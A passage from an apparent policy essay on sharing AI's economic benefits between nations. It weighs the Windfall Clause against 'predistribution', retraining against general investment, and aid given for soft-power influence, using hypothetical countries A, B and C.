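Most of these payments would arrive after AI had made some people very rich. In the Collective Intelligence Project's essay, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue that this is too late. A company that earned more than 1% of world output would be so powerful that it might overturn or ignore its promise to share. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and its profits were smaller. The United States government later broke it up. Huang and Manning think governments would probably break up an AI company before it reached the 1% threshold, in which case the Windfall Clause would never pay out.

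They prefer "predistribution", which means giving people the means early on to earn a good living from AI, so that there is less inequality to correct later. Their suggestions include wider ownership of AI companies, shared computing power, support for neglected languages, and tools that extend what workers can do. Part of the argument is political. When business owners need workers, those workers can bargain and their votes count for more, whereas people who live on transfers have to hope that the rich keep paying. This argument is even stronger between countries, since B's people cannot vote in A.

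Suppose A spends $3 billion a year for five years on training and new industries in B. If this halves B's eventual loss of $15 billion a year, it saves $7.5 billion a year and recovers the full $15 billion spent in two years. But if the money trains clerks for jobs that the next model can also do, A will have spent $15 billion and B will still lose the same amount every year. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that technology may move faster than people can retrain. That risk makes general investments safer than training for particular jobs. Electricity and internet connections in C will be useful whatever AI can do in ten years, and shares in A's companies become more valuable just when training fails.

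If A owes B only compensation, it has little reason to act early, because B hasn't yet lost anything. Beneficence gives A a good reason, since prevention is often cheaper than relief. But early spending would not cancel a later debt. If A had wronged B, the training would reduce what A owed only as far as it had reduced B's loss.

### Sharing benefits for influence

Frontier states may also share AI for reasons unrelated to what they owe. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump administration officials have promoted American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. China has its own programme. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) compare this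 kind of benefit sharing to foreign aid because both are contests for soft power. They expect such sharing to concentrate power further in the United States and China.

Help given for selfish reasons can still do good. The Marshall Plan won the United States allies and customers, and it also helped Western Europe rebuild after the Second World War. If A gives C a good tuberculosis diagnostic to keep a rival out, patients in C get the same diagnosis as they would if A had acted out of kindness. A bargain can even be fair to both sides, for instance if B adopts safety rules that protect everyone and gets computing power in return.

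But the motive does affect who gets the help. A would help B if its motive were compensation, and C if it were beneficence. A foreign ministry looking for influence would favour countries with minerals, a useful port or a vote that might change, and B and C may have none of these. It would also prefer help that it could threaten to withdraw, such as access to a model on A's servers. Dennis and colleagues list such coercion among the main dangers of benefit sharing.

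Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries with large markets should use them to demand better terms, and they mention India as a possible leader. Rivalry between frontier states may help smaller countries too, at least for a while. If two frontier states both want C's friendship, C can ask each for clinics C would own and models it could run itself. C's position would be much weaker if one of them won the contest or the two agreed to stop competing, because C would still have the same need but nobody would have a strategic reason to meet it.
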